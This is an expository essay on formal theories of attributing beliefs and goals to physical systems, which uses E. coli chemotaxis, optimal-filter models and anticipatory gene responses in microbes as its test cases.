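One of their examples is a machine that counts how many more readings of +1 than of −1 it has received. The molecular counter in the bacterium is the same machine, if +1 stands for a rise in sugar and there are no random reversals. Suppose a rise occurs 75% of the time when the cell swims up and 25% of the time when it swims down. A consistent map then gives "up" a probability of 50% at a count of 0, 75% at 1 and 90% at 2. Moving from a count of 1 to 2, for example, changes the probability from 0.75 to (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9.

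But the earlier figures of 60% and 40%, which gave 60% for a count of 1 and 69% for a count of 2, are just as consistent. There is even a consistent interpretation in which rises are more common when the cell is swimming down, so a high count means "down". Nothing about the counter favors any of these interpretations, as Virgo and colleagues accept. We can test whether an interpretation is consistent by measuring how the machine moves between states. Choosing between consistent interpretations requires outside information, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for.

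The equation involves the machine's internal states but not its real surroundings, so a machine can have beliefs that are consistent but false. If someone moved the bacterium to a place where sugar behaved differently, it would keep updating its beliefs correctly from a wrong model. This is an advantage over definitions based on correlation, which don't allow for false beliefs. The approach also differs from the original versions of the free-energy principle, which derive the model from the system's actual environment.

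The definition excludes a surprising number of machines. If the same reading can take a machine from one state to any of several others, those states must all be assigned the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one posterior. If every state can follow every other state whatever the reading, all states must be assigned the same belief and the interpretation is trivial. A transition with a one-in-a-billion chance constrains the beliefs as much as a certain one. The numbers of molecules in a real cell fluctuate at random, so even a cell that followed the gradient extremely well would probably not satisfy the exact equation.

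Virgo and colleagues expect that similar equations exist for approximate inference. Wentworth holds that a system that roughly satisfies his equation is roughly using the corresponding model. Both ideas are plausible, but if we accept either, the result of any test on a real cell will depend on how much error the experimenter allows.

The definition is also too broad in some cases. It doesn't constrain what a machine does after a reading that is impossible under its model. One example machine in the 2021 paper has three states, meaning "unsure", "certain of 1" and "certain of 2". The first reading makes it certain, and if a later reading contradicts this, the machine can jump to a new state at random and still count as a consistent reasoner. The rock with a clock also meets the definition, since it takes in no readings and its "beliefs" only have to alternate with the waves.

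### Adding goals

A machine that only updates beliefs is not yet an agent, because it has no goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add them. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard description of a decision problem. It specifies hidden states, how actions change them, what readings they produce and how much reward each action earns in each hidden state. The solution is a policy that maximises expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Biehl and Virgo count a machine as solving a POMDP if its beliefs are consistent and its action in every state y is the best one for the belief assigned to y:

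action(y) = π*(ψ(y))

where π* is the optimal policy. To show that such machines exist, they build one from a problem that the researcher Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states, and it switches from one action to the other at 0.1188.

Biehl and Virgo were inspired by Dennett, who recommends treating a system as an agent when this predicts its behaviour better than physics does. They drop this comparison and assume that the researcher already knows the physics completely, as the biologists do in Wentworth's thought experiment. The machine never observes any reward, so the goal exists only in the interpretation. They therefore use "agent" for the machine together with an interpretation, not for the machine alone.

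Adding goals does not necessarily narrow down the beliefs, even though each belief now has to fit an action, because beliefs and goals can compensate for each other. Suppose that a cell has the same counter, but the hidden state is whether sugar is plentiful, and the cell makes a digestive enzyme whenever the count is above zero. If it makes the enzyme, it gains 4 when sugar is plentiful and loses some amount when it is not. If it makes none, it gains 0. Assume that the enzyme affects neither the supply of sugar nor the later readings.

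| | Mild waste, weak evidence | Serious waste, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each reading | 60% | 75% |
| Cost of a wasted enzyme | 5 | 8 |
| Expected value of the enzyme at a count of 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Expected value of the enzyme at a count of 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

In both columns, the best policy is to make the enzyme when the count is 1 or more and not otherwise, which is what the cell does. Its chemistry and behaviour fit a high estimate of sensor reliability with a heavy penalty for waste as well as they fit a lower estimate with a lighter penalty.

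### A theorem about attributing beliefs from outside

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system only by how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, ignoring its internal states. They pair the system with an imaginary environment that sends a "success" signal the system cannot see. If no other way of responding has a higher chance of at least one success in that environment, an observer may say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants the success to happen.

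Every system has an interpretation of this kind, because in an environment where success is certain whatever happens, every policy is optimal. A stricter test requires the system's behaviour to be the only optimal policy. McGregor and colleagues show that the systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which never act at random. A random policy fails because it is a mixture of deterministic policies, and if the mixture is optimal, they are optimal too. Any deterministic system passes because one can imagine an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. A rock lying on a beach, for example, can be interpreted as an agent that believes it will fail if it moves at all.

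They call this, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), which contains the proofs, also questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. This seems too strong. The theorem shows that some set of beliefs and goals always fits, but a statistical test could still give the rock's peculiar beliefs a very low prior probability, though it would need a defensible way to choose its priors.

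McGregor and colleagues also show that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system can depend on its goal. Suppose a task begins with a 90% chance of success. After a success the system is in environment X, and after a failure it is in environment Y, but it cannot tell which. Action A would bring success in X, and action B would bring success in Y. If only the first success matters, the system should always choose B, because its choice matters only if it has failed and is therefore in Y. An onlooker would say that the system is probably in X, but it acts as though it were certainly in Y. They prove that one can always attribute to an optimal system beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, provided that the update also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded. They call this value-laden filtering. One can recover ordinary Bayesian updating by redefining the goal so that success happens at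 most once, which gives the same behaviour a different history of beliefs.

These results change if the system has limited resources. Consider a driver who needs to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Turning off with a probability of one half succeeds a quarter of the time, the best a driver without memory can do. McGregor and colleagues find that in problems of this type a random policy can be the only optimal one, and that value-laden filtering may fail. Their framework currently provides no way to rank the interpretations it permits, and they suspect that such limits will help.

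### Is there a fact about what the bacterium believes?

Followers of Dennett would not be surprised that so many interpretations fit. A commenter who took this view told Wentworth that *E. coli* has no single set of wants and no single way of dividing up the world. Different attributions have different advantages, and none has to be the best overall. If this is right, Wentworth's original question about the bacterium's model and goals has no unique answer, even for someone who knows all the physics.

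These attributions still depend on facts about the system. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to the moving shapes in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules about their neighbours. Someone who tracks the shapes can describe and predict the grid much more briefly than someone who lists every cell, and this difference is an objective fact about the grid. Virgo and colleagues take a similar position about the belief maps in their theorem for embodied agents. An observer has to choose where the agent's boundary lies, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal, but the patterns that make an interpretation possible belong to the system. They suggest that researchers might reduce the observer's role by scoring these choices numerically, or by prioritising goals with a biological basis, such as staying alive.

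Wentworth first replied that his equation is unambiguous because some calculations embed a given kind of model and others do not. That is true, but it shows only that some interpretations are wrong. His better reply is about levels of description. A small amount of water contains about 10²⁴ molecules, yet engineers predict its flow with the Navier–Stokes equations, which use only the average density and momentum in each small region. Given general properties of the fluid, those averages are enough to predict their own future values.

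Most other choices of variables lack this property, which Wentworth calls closure. An engineer who also tracked how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds was in each region would need further statistics to predict it, and perhaps more to predict those. If she left out the density in some regions, her predictions for the others would soon go wrong. Wentworth expects that only a few descriptions of a system are closed, and that describing a human as an agent with wants is one of them. This is part of his wider work on natural abstractions.

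The commenter replied that even someone who started with the right model of a human would find other good models close by, since a person together with their phone is also fairly predictable, as are systems slightly larger or smaller than a person. The commenter thought that choosing the model that predicts best for its size would give the wrong answer. Agent models are also often poor predictors. Knowing what someone wants helps very little in predicting the exact words they will write. Wentworth conceded that prediction alone would not single out one model, but thought that structural requirements such as closure would rule out most of the candidates.

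The counter suggests that each of them is right about a different part of the problem. The counter is closed because the next count depends only on the present count and the next reading. This is a good reason to describe the cell by its count rather than by the position of every molecule. Closure can identify the variables that carry a belief, but it does not determine the belief's content, such as whether a count of 2 means 69% or 90%. It also does not determine how much weight the cell gives to avoiding waste.

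Computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict processes from their past, has a related result. Cosma Shalizi, one of its developers, reports in his Bactra Review piece on Dennett's *Brainchildren* that the theory's best predictive description of a process is unique, apart from technicalities. He declined to say what this meant for Dennett. The result is encouraging for Wentworth's search for the right variables, but a unique way of predicting the cell does not give a unique account of what the cell believes.

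The two sides expect different results from the complete simulation in Wentworth's thought experiment. If he is right, most small changes to a good set of variables will make its predictions much worse, and researchers who use different methods will arrive at the same few sets. At least one of these will include variables that behave like beliefs and goals. If the commenter is right, predictions will get worse only gradually as the variables change. Researchers will find many overlapping descriptions of the cell as an agent, each better for some purposes, and the cell's goals will differ from one description to another.

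Measurements of the cell's natural surroundings could narrow the choice further. If rises in sugar accompany upward swimming 60% of the time where the bacterium evolved, then its beliefs are accurate only under the 60% interpretation. Preferring that interpretation assumes that evolution has fitted the cell to its environment. Biologists can check this assumption by comparing the chemistry of chemotaxis, the cell's movement towards food, with the best possible filter for the signals it receives.

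## Whether E. coli carries a model of its chemical gradient

The chemistry that guides *E. coli* towards food has the same mathematical form as an optimal filter for estimating the cell's swimming direction. But the world model in that filter is very small, and some of its numbers fit the real cell badly. Biologists can also explain much of the cell's success without assuming that it estimates anything.

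### How the cell climbs a gradient

Between tumbles, the cell swims in fairly straight stretches called runs. A run usually lasts about a second, but it tends to last longer while the concentration of an attractant, such as sugar, is rising. The cell relies on changes over time because it is too small to reliably compare the concentrations at its two ends before random collisions turn it (Endres, 2026, *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*).

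*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* (Andrews, Yi and Iglesias, 2006) describes the reactions that control whether the cell runs or tumbles. Receptors in the cell's membrane, which bind the attractant, form complexes with CheA, a kinase (an enzyme that transfers phosphate groups to other proteins). CheA passes phosphate to the protein CheY, which then makes the flagellar motors turn clockwise, and the cell tumbles. When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the cell keeps running.

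Slower reactions provide a memory. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheA activates CheB, so high CheA activity speeds up their removal and low activity lets them build up. If the concentration rises and then stays constant, CheA activity drops within a fraction of a second. Methyl groups then accumulate until activity returns to its old level, which takes about ten seconds. Biologists call this return adaptation, and it relies on the kind of integral feedback that the internal model principle describes. The methylation level of an adapted cell reflects the concentration over the last several seconds, and the cell in effect compares the present concentration with that recent level.

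A widely used model by Tu and colleagues reduces all this to three equations:

a = 1 / (1 + e^f)

f = N(ln L − αm)

dm/dt = F(a)

Here a is the receptor activity, the fraction of receptor complexes in the active state, and f is the difference in free energy between the active and inactive states, apart from a constant. L is the concentration of attractant and m is the methylation level. N reflects how many receptors switch together, which determines the cell's sensitivity, and α is how strongly methylation affects f. The function F decreases as activity rises and is zero at the adapted level.

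Suppose N is 6, the adapted activity is 0.28 and the concentration suddenly rises by 10%. Then f increases by 6 × ln 1.1 = 0.57, and activity drops to 0.18. Since this is below the adapted level, m increases until activity returns to 0.28.

### The filter and the chemistry

Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, calculated how a swimmer should work out its heading from noisy readings. Their swimmer moves along a line at speed v and faces either up or down a gradient of steepness c. Tumbles switch it from up to down at rate r₋ and from down to up at rate r₊. The concentration L rises exponentially along the line, so ln L rises at a constant rate vc while the swimmer faces up and falls at the same rate while it faces down. With their reference values, L changes by about 2% per second.

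The swimmer's only input is a reading, Y, which is the sum of ln L and a random walk of strength σ. Let Z be the probability that the swimmer is facing down, given all its readings so far. Filtering theory gives a rule for keeping Z up to date:

dZ/dt = −R(Z − p̄) − K Z(1 − Z) dY/dt

The term with R is a prediction that accounts for tumbles by pulling Z towards p̄, the prior probability of facing down. The term with K updates Z using the evidence, so a rising reading lowers Z and a falling reading raises it. The filter is optimal if R = r₊ + r₋, p̄ = r₋/(r₊ + r₋) and K = 2vc/σ. The gain K is larger when the gradient is steep or the noise is weak, because the readings are then more informative.

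To compare this with the chemistry, Nakamura and Kobayashi rewrote the filter in terms of θ, the log odds of facing up. They collected the accumulated effect of the predictions in a separate variable, μ:

Z = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

θ = KY − κμ

dμ/dt = −(R/κ)(Z − p̄) / [Z(1 − Z)]

The constant κ only sets the scale of μ and can have any positive value. Apart from the noise, these equations have the same form as the three equations for the receptors:

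| In the cell | In the filter |
|---|---|
| Receptor activity, a | Posterior probability of facing down, Z |
| Free energy difference, f | Log odds of facing up, θ |
| Methylation level, m | Prediction term, μ |
| Cooperativity of the receptors, N | Gain, K |
| Adapted activity | Prior probability of facing down, p̄ |

On this interpretation, the 10% rise in concentration lowers the cell's probability of facing down the gradient from 28% to 18%. The concentration then stays constant, which is evidence for neither direction, so the probability gradually returns to its prior value.

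The match also gives methylation a purpose. It corresponds to the allowance for random reversals, which makes old evidence count for less. If tumbles never changed the swimmer's direction, R would be zero, μ would stay constant, and the log odds would rise and fall with the log of the concentration, like the molecular counter that never discounts old evidence.

The world model in this filter contains one hidden variable with two values, up and down. It also contains the rate at which that variable switches, the prior probability of "down", and a gain that combines the swimming speed, the steepness of the gradient and the noise. It does not include the position of the food, the distance to it or the three dimensions in which a real cell swims.

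A much richer model is possible in principle. Auconi, Novak and Friedrich (2021), in *Research Notes*, study a simulated agent that keeps a probability for every possible location of its target. The agent has an exact formula for how often molecules should reach it at each distance from the target, and it updates all the probabilities as molecules arrive. In its most efficient strategy, it moves in the direction it expects to yield the most information about the target. Auconi and colleagues say this may be unrealistic for bacteria, though they think it feasible for robots that navigate by smell.

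### How well the numbers fit

The first two receptor equations match the filter for reasons that have little to do with bacteria. Anything that switches between two states in thermal equilibrium follows the formula for a, and so does the probability of any two-valued hidden variable when written in terms of its log odds. The third equation is the real test, because an optimal filter requires F to have a particular shape.

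Shimizu, Tu and Berg measured F in 2010 by exposing cells to concentrations that rose or fell exponentially. During such a ramp, ln L changes at a constant rate, and activity settles at the level where methylation just keeps pace. F at that level therefore equals the ramp rate divided by α. Nakamura and Kobayashi fitted their theoretical curve to these measurements by adjusting two numbers, R/κ and p̄. The curve fits well, and both it and the data slope gently around an activity of 0.5 and fall steeply near 1. With the fitted values, the receptors should lose methyl groups about eight times as fast at an activity of 0.9 as at 0.5.

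The two free parameters determine where the curve crosses zero and how large it is, so the theory predicts only its shape. The matching shape is some evidence for the theory, but not much. Biologists already suspected that the steep fall occurs because active CheA switches on CheB. This mechanism could be the cause whether or not the curve helps the cell filter noise.

The fitted value of p̄ is about 0.28, from which Nakamura and Kobayashi infer that *E. coli* has a prior expectation of swimming up the gradient. But p̄ is the activity at which the curve crosses zero, which is the adapted level. In their model, a swimmer that faced down the gradient 28% of the time would face up 72% of the time and advance at 44% of its swimming speed. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, tracked real cells in shallow gradients. In the steepest of these,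 the cells advanced at only about 8% of their swimming speed, which corresponds to facing down about 46% of the time, so 0.28 would be far too optimistic as a prior for those gradients.

The prior inferred from the data also depends on the model. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2021), in *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis*, added the decision to tumble. In their model, each tumble reverses the swimmer with a probability of one half, so the prior is 0.5, and the swimmer is penalized for departing from a constant tumble rate. The optimal strategy is to run the filter and tumble more often as the probability of facing down the gradient increases. Because the tumble rate varies with Z, the predicted curve for F becomes lopsided and crosses zero differently. It fits the same data without the prior of 0.28. Nakamura and Kobayashi consider this the more natural explanation, and it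 probably is, but the measurements therefore did not establish the cell's prior.

The switching rate is a bigger problem. The fit gives R/κ ≈ 0.0028 per second, where κ corresponds to αN. Nakamura and Kobayashi use an earlier estimate of N = 6, which makes κ about 12 and R about 0.034 per second. Measurements of tumbling suggest that the optimal value is between roughly 0.3 and 1 per second. The filter is therefore tuned for a swimmer whose past direction stays informative for about 30 seconds on average, whereas a real cell's does so for only one to three seconds.

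They suggest three explanations. Most experiments use cells in plain liquid, but cells tumble less often in polymer solutions, which may be closer to their natural conditions. The value of N may also be too low, since other estimates put it between 15 and 20. Finally, evolution may have optimised the structure of the network but not its parameters, because the best gain varies between environments.

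A short calculation shows how far the larger estimates of N help. With N = 6 and κ = 12, α is 2, so R = 0.0028 × 2 × N:

| N | R (per second) | Factor by which R falls short of 0.3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.034 | 9 to 30 |
| 15 | 0.084 | 4 to 12 |
| 20 | 0.112 | 3 to 9 |

The larger estimates narrow the gap but do not close it. N would have to exceed 50 for R to reach 0.3.

R can also be checked without using N. Near the adapted level, the filter's estimate returns to the prior at the rate R, so R should equal one divided by the adaptation time. Mattingly and colleagues measured an adaptation time of 9.9 seconds, which gives 0.10 per second. This agrees with the larger estimates of N, so 0.034 was probably too low. But in the same experiments, a cell's velocity along the gradient lost its correlation with its past values at 0.86 per second, more than eight times as fast.

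Slower tumbling in natural conditions could account for part of this discrepancy. It cannot remove all turning, because random collisions, which the model ignores, also turn a cell during its runs. Nakamura and Kobayashi's simulations of a filter with the wrong gain lend some support to the third explanation. A filter tuned to a weak signal still worked moderately well in most conditions, and its errors never increased when the signal was stronger than the one it was tuned for. However, these simulations varied the gain, whereas the measured discrepancy is in the switching rate.

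### How much information the cell gets

A cell could have the structure of a good filter and still be very bad at sensing. To find out how well it senses, one needs to measure how much information it acquires about its surroundings. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. But even a cell that ignored the attractant would have mutual information between its swimming and the changes in concentration it encounters, because swimming through the gradient causes those changes.

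Mattingly and colleagues therefore use transfer entropy, which measures the influence of the signal on the cell without the influence of the cell on the signal. The relevant signal, s, is the rate of change of ln L. For kinase activity, a later version of the measure is:

information rate = I(a(t + dt); s(t) | past activity) / dt, for very small dt

I(…) is the mutual information between the next value of the activity and the present signal, given past activity. The information rate is how fast new information arrives, in bits per second.

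In the 2021 experiments, they glued cells in place, raised and lowered the concentration by 10%, and recorded the responses of 442 cells. They measured kinase activity with FRET, which detects when two fluorescent proteins are close together. They also recorded random fluctuations in 262 cells at a constant concentration, and filmed free-swimming cells to measure the signals that cells receive as they swim. From these measurements they calculated an information rate of 0.22g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimetre. The rate is 0.002 bits per second when the concentration varies over a scale of 10 millimetres, and 0.035 when it varies over 2.5 millimetres. Their later work gives a rate of about 0.01 bits per second in a centimetre-long gradient. A cell would need about 1 bit per run to determine whether it was heading up or down the gradient.

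Mattingly and colleagues proved that the maximum speed at which a cell can climb a gradient is proportional to the square root of its information rate. Even at 0.01 bits per second, a cell can climb at about 6% of its swimming speed. Real cells reached 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information in their kinase activity, so they lose little of the useful information between the kinases and the motors.

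In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025, published in *Nature Physics* in 2026), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues then asked how much information was available to the cell. Attractant molecules reach the receptors at random, about 120,000 per second at a concentration of 1 micromolar, and no cell can get more information than these arrivals contain. In shallow gradients, *E. coli* gets about a hundredth of the available information or less, with a maximum of 1.4% at the concentration where it did best. These measurements contradict Berg and Purcell's 1977 argument that bacteria come close to the limit.

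The fraction rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient studied, mainly because an ideal sensor has little room to improve there. Cells in the top 5% of the population may come about five times closer to the limit than typical cells, but are still far from it. Most of the noise comes from slow fluctuations inside the cell, not from the random arrival of molecules. Since a cell's speed up the gradient depends on the square root of the information, a cell with a hundredth of the information should climb about ten times slower than an ideal one with the same swimming speed and run length. The paper's simulations agree well with this relationship.

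E. coli can climb a gradient even if each decision to tumble is only slightly better than chance, because it makes progress over many runs. Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that a cell must measure the gradient reliably, and so in effect form a belief about it, during a single run. In simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, cells climbed a gradient where the signal was about 35 times weaker than Berg and Purcell's criterion requires.

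These results don't refute the filtering theory, because a filter can make the best use of a poor sensor. The theory models noise as a random walk, which is more like slow fluctuations inside the cell than like errors in counting molecules, which are independent from one moment to the next. Other claims of optimality may be harder to defend. Andrews and colleagues found that the cell's filtering matched the optimum reasonably well for one particular gradient and concentration, but they attributed the noise to the binding of attractant. If most of the noise has another source, they may have compared the cell with the wrong optimum.

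Kinase activity also need not be the cell's estimate of anything. Activity takes about ten seconds to recover from a change in concentration, so low activity may mean that the cell is swimming up the gradient now or did so several seconds ago. Later steps in the pathway could distinguish these cases by responding to how activity has changed. Mattingly and colleagues allow for this by calculating the best estimate obtainable from the whole history of kinase activity. Nakamura and Kobayashi instead equate activity at each moment with the posterior. If the motors decode the activity further, slow adaptation is less of a defect, but the entry for activity in the table of correspondences is wrong.

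### An explanation without estimates

Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that a cell can climb gradients well with very little information. In his simplest model, a tumble is equally likely to point the cell in any direction, and the gradient affects only the length of the next run. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short. In a shallow gradient, these errors cancel on average, so the cell's average speed up the gradient depends on how steep the gradient is and how strongly the cell responds, but not on how noisy its measurements are.

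He contrasts this with the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which compares concentrations across its body to choose a direction. If its estimate is wrong, it moves the wrong way, and these errors do not cancel. Measurements are consistent with this contrast. The accuracy of the amoeba's movement depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, whereas the speed of *E. coli* varies little over wide ranges of background concentration, even though more molecules arrive at higher concentrations.

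This result and the finding that an ideal cell would climb much faster can both be true, because Endres holds the strength of the cell's response fixed and changes the noise, while Mattingly and colleagues look for the best response at a given information rate. A cell with better information could gain speed by responding differently. Endres also assumes that the noise is independent of the signal and that the response is proportional to the signal, so his result may fail in steep gradients.

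His model weakens the argument that the cell must be estimating its direction because it succeeds. A cell that simply runs longer when the concentration rises would also succeed. But the optimal filter would produce much the same behaviour, so observing an ordinary cell in an ordinary gradient will not show which of the two it uses.

### Tests that could separate the two

Changing the statistics of the gradient would be more informative. If evolution has shaped the network to estimate the cell's direction, the gain K should increase in steeper gradients. R should increase and adaptation should become faster in surroundings that make the cell turn more often.

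Andrews and colleagues make similar predictions about the cutoff frequency of the cell's filter, which determines how quickly the cell discards old readings. The best cutoff rises with the steepness of the gradient and falls as the average concentration or the noise increases. In their simulations, cells with the best cutoff climbed about 250 micrometres in 80 seconds, while cells with a cutoff about four times higher climbed only 70. Malaguti and ten Wolde (2021), in *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems*, likewise predict that the best averaging time depends on how the signal varies and on the number of receptors. They find that the measured averaging time of about 100 milliseconds suits shallow gradients.

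One match of this kind is weak evidence, since a theorist can usually find some environment for which a given cell is optimal. The evidence would be much stronger if populations evolved in several different environments and their parameters changed as predicted in each. Laboratory strains have already been through an unplanned version of this experiment, because researchers have selected them for decades for their ability to migrate in groups, which create gradients far steeper than those in the experiments on information. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that such cells may not need an accurate sensor. If so, wild strains from places with shallow gradients should get more information than laboratory strains.

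Mutants offer a quicker test, because changing the amounts of CheR and CheB changes the adaptation time. If kinase activity is the posterior, making adaptation several times faster should improve the estimate and help the cell climb the gradient, because the cell normally adapts too slowly for how often it turns. If the motors decode the history of the activity, the change should help less. Adding mutations that make tumbles rarer would test the theory further, since the best adaptation time should then be longer. Such a shift would be stronger evidence than an improvement in only one of these strains, which would be easy to explain in other ways.

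Endres proposes measuring how fast cells climb the gradient while separately varying the noise outside and inside them. If he is right, moderate amounts of extra noise should have little effect on their average climbing speed in shallow gradients. That result would show that the accuracy of any estimate the cell makes matters little in such gradients, but not that the cell lacks an estimate.

### The scrambling test

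None of these tests establishes whether the information matters to the cell. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs in order to keep existing. They compare the system's actual future with one in which its correlations with its surroundings have been scrambled. A "viability function" measures how well the system maintains itself in each case, and the difference is the value of the information. They use negative entropy for this function because only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a cell's atoms make a living cell.

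For example, swapping rocks between fields has almost no effect on how long they last, so the information in a rock has almost no value. The same is true of swapping hurricanes between places over warm seas. But a bird that has hidden its food is more likely to starve if it is moved to a different forest. The beach rock whose position and age encode the waves would fail this test, since it would last just as long if the encoding were wrong. A mutant bacterium that swam away from food would get a negative score.

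Unlike the bird, whose information is already stored when the test begins, a bacterium keeps acquiring information as it swims. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy from the environment to the system. The cell still receives inputs and responds to them, but the inputs no longer depend on where the cell is.

They also scramble information selectively to find which part affects an agent's survival. In one simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five locations and has exact information, 2.32 bits, about which of them contains food. The agent can eat from its own location or a neighbouring one, so it loses nothing if it cannot distinguish the three in the middle. Only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits affect its survival.

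This is a good test of use, and it does not require deciding in advance what the cell believes. But the scientist has to choose the viability function, the timescale and the boundary of the system. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that their function, unlike most utility functions, applies to any physical system, and that researchers might eventually derive one from the system's own dynamics. The test also cannot show that a cell computes a posterior, because a cell with Endres's simple rule would lose just as much viability if its inputs became random.

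A more serious limitation is that this definition doesn't allow a prior to be systematically wrong. It defines the meaning of an internal state as the distribution of surroundings that actually accompany it, after useless correlations are removed, and that distribution is by definition correct for the environment under study. The definition of Virgo and colleagues does allow a cell to update correctly from a false model, which is how we would want to describe a cell whose model predicts that its direction will last ten times longer than it does.

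Selective scrambling could still test how large the cell's model is. Mattingly and colleagues used a device that changes the concentration around a cell held in place in about 100 milliseconds. In principle, a computer could read the cell's kinase activity, move a virtual cell accordingly and deliver the concentration at its new position. The experimenter could then make the concentration rise or fall at one standard rate, so that the signal carried only whether the virtual cell was heading up or down the gradient. If the virtual cell climbed as fast as it did with the full signal, the two-valued variable in Nakamura and Kobayashi's filter would be enough to explain the climb. If it climbed more slowly, the cell must also be using information about how quickly the concentration changes, which varies with its angle to the gradient, and their model would be too small.

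## Microbes that respond to events before they happen

Some microbes respond to events before they happen, which is stronger evidence for an internal model than tracking is. A bacterium that climbs a sugar gradient responds to changes its receptors have already registered, so a simple rule can explain its success as well as an estimate can. But an event cannot cause a response that comes before it, so a microbe that anticipates an event must be responding to an earlier cue. Something inside it must link that cue to what usually follows, so it has in effect stored a regularity in its surroundings.

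An early response can also have more mundane explanations. It might help the cell deal with the cue itself, or it might be an unavoidable side effect of the cell's chemistry. Experimenters therefore check whether the response occurs even when the event never comes, whether it is useless or harmful before the event, and whether a population loses it after living where the event doesn't follow the cue.

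### Warmth before low oxygen

When *E. coli* enters a mammal's mouth, its surroundings warm to 37°C at once, but the oxygen runs out only later, as the cell moves into the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested whether warming alone prepares the cell for low oxygen. They warmed cultures from 25°C to 37°C, kept the oxygen high, and measured gene expression, which is how actively a cell reads each gene. The cells turned down genes for respiration with oxygen and turned up genes for an enzyme that works better when oxygen is scarce.

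Across the whole genome, the changes in gene expression after warming had a correlation of 0.39 with those after a drop in oxygen. The changes after the drop in oxygen had a correlation of only −0.06 with those after ultraviolet light and 0.11 with those after osmotic stress, so a general stress response is unlikely to explain the similarity between warming and the drop in oxygen.

To test whether the link was unavoidable, Tagkopoulos and colleagues evolved the bacteria under reversed conditions, with oxygen rising about 40 minutes after each warming. In fewer than 100 generations, growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase increased by more than 50%. Sixteen minutes after warming, the correlation between the bacteria's response and the low-oxygen response was 0.53 in the original strain and 0.19 in the evolved one. The link is evidently not an unavoidable result of the cell's chemistry.

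It is less clear which natural pattern the link between warming and low oxygen reflects. Tagkopoulos and colleagues concede that it could be some other pattern in the wild. Warm water, for example, holds less oxygen than cold water. The link also runs in both directions, since a drop in oxygen turns on genes that protect against heat. That is odd for a prediction, because in the gut the warmth comes first. They suggest that the cell also uses signals that occur together to recognise where it is. If so, some of the response to warming may come from recognising its current surroundings rather than predicting a drop in oxygen.

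### Lactose before maltose

*E. coli* meets the sugar lactose early in the gut and the sugar maltose further down. Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that the cells' responses to the two sugars reflect this order. Cells that received lactose also made small amounts of the proteins for digesting maltose, but maltose did not have the corresponding effect on the proteins for lactose (Carl Zimmer, *Microcosm Week*, 2009). If the cells were only recognising that they were in the gut, each sugar should trigger production of the proteins for the other.

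Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether the response helps. Cells grew faster on maltose if they had been exposed to lactose first. Other sugars gave no such advantage, and maltose did not speed up growth on lactose. After 500 generations on lactose without maltose, bacteria could still digest maltose and made the maltose proteins in response to it, but they no longer made them in response to lactose. Wine yeast shows the same asymmetry. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) reports that the heat of early fermentation turns on genes that help yeast cope with the stresses of the next stage.

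It is easy to overcount cases like these. In *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022) used the positions of seven nutrients along the gut to predict which nutrients should turn on the genes for using others. Measurements matched 67% of the expected anticipatory responses. One prediction that failed involved galactose, which is plentiful before maltose but turns the maltose genes off. Random mutation produced strains in which galactose turned these genes on, but three of the strains were 12% to 20% less fit than the original even when maltose arrived an hour after galactose, so preparing early apparently did more harm than good.

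Rai and colleagues describe the natural response to galactose as negative anticipation. I think this is a mistake, because if turning the genes on and turning them off both count as anticipation, no measurement could be evidence against anticipation.

*Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* reports a broader search in another species, *Shewanella oneidensis*. Among 203 pairs of growth conditions, only two showed significant signs that one condition turned on genes needed for the other. In the clearer case, amino acids turned on genes for growth on gelatin, probably because the cell cannot distinguish amino acids from the short chains in gelatin. This kind of confusion can look like foresight. The low count is unsurprising because the search covered every suitable pair of laboratory conditions, rather than conditions known to follow one another in nature.

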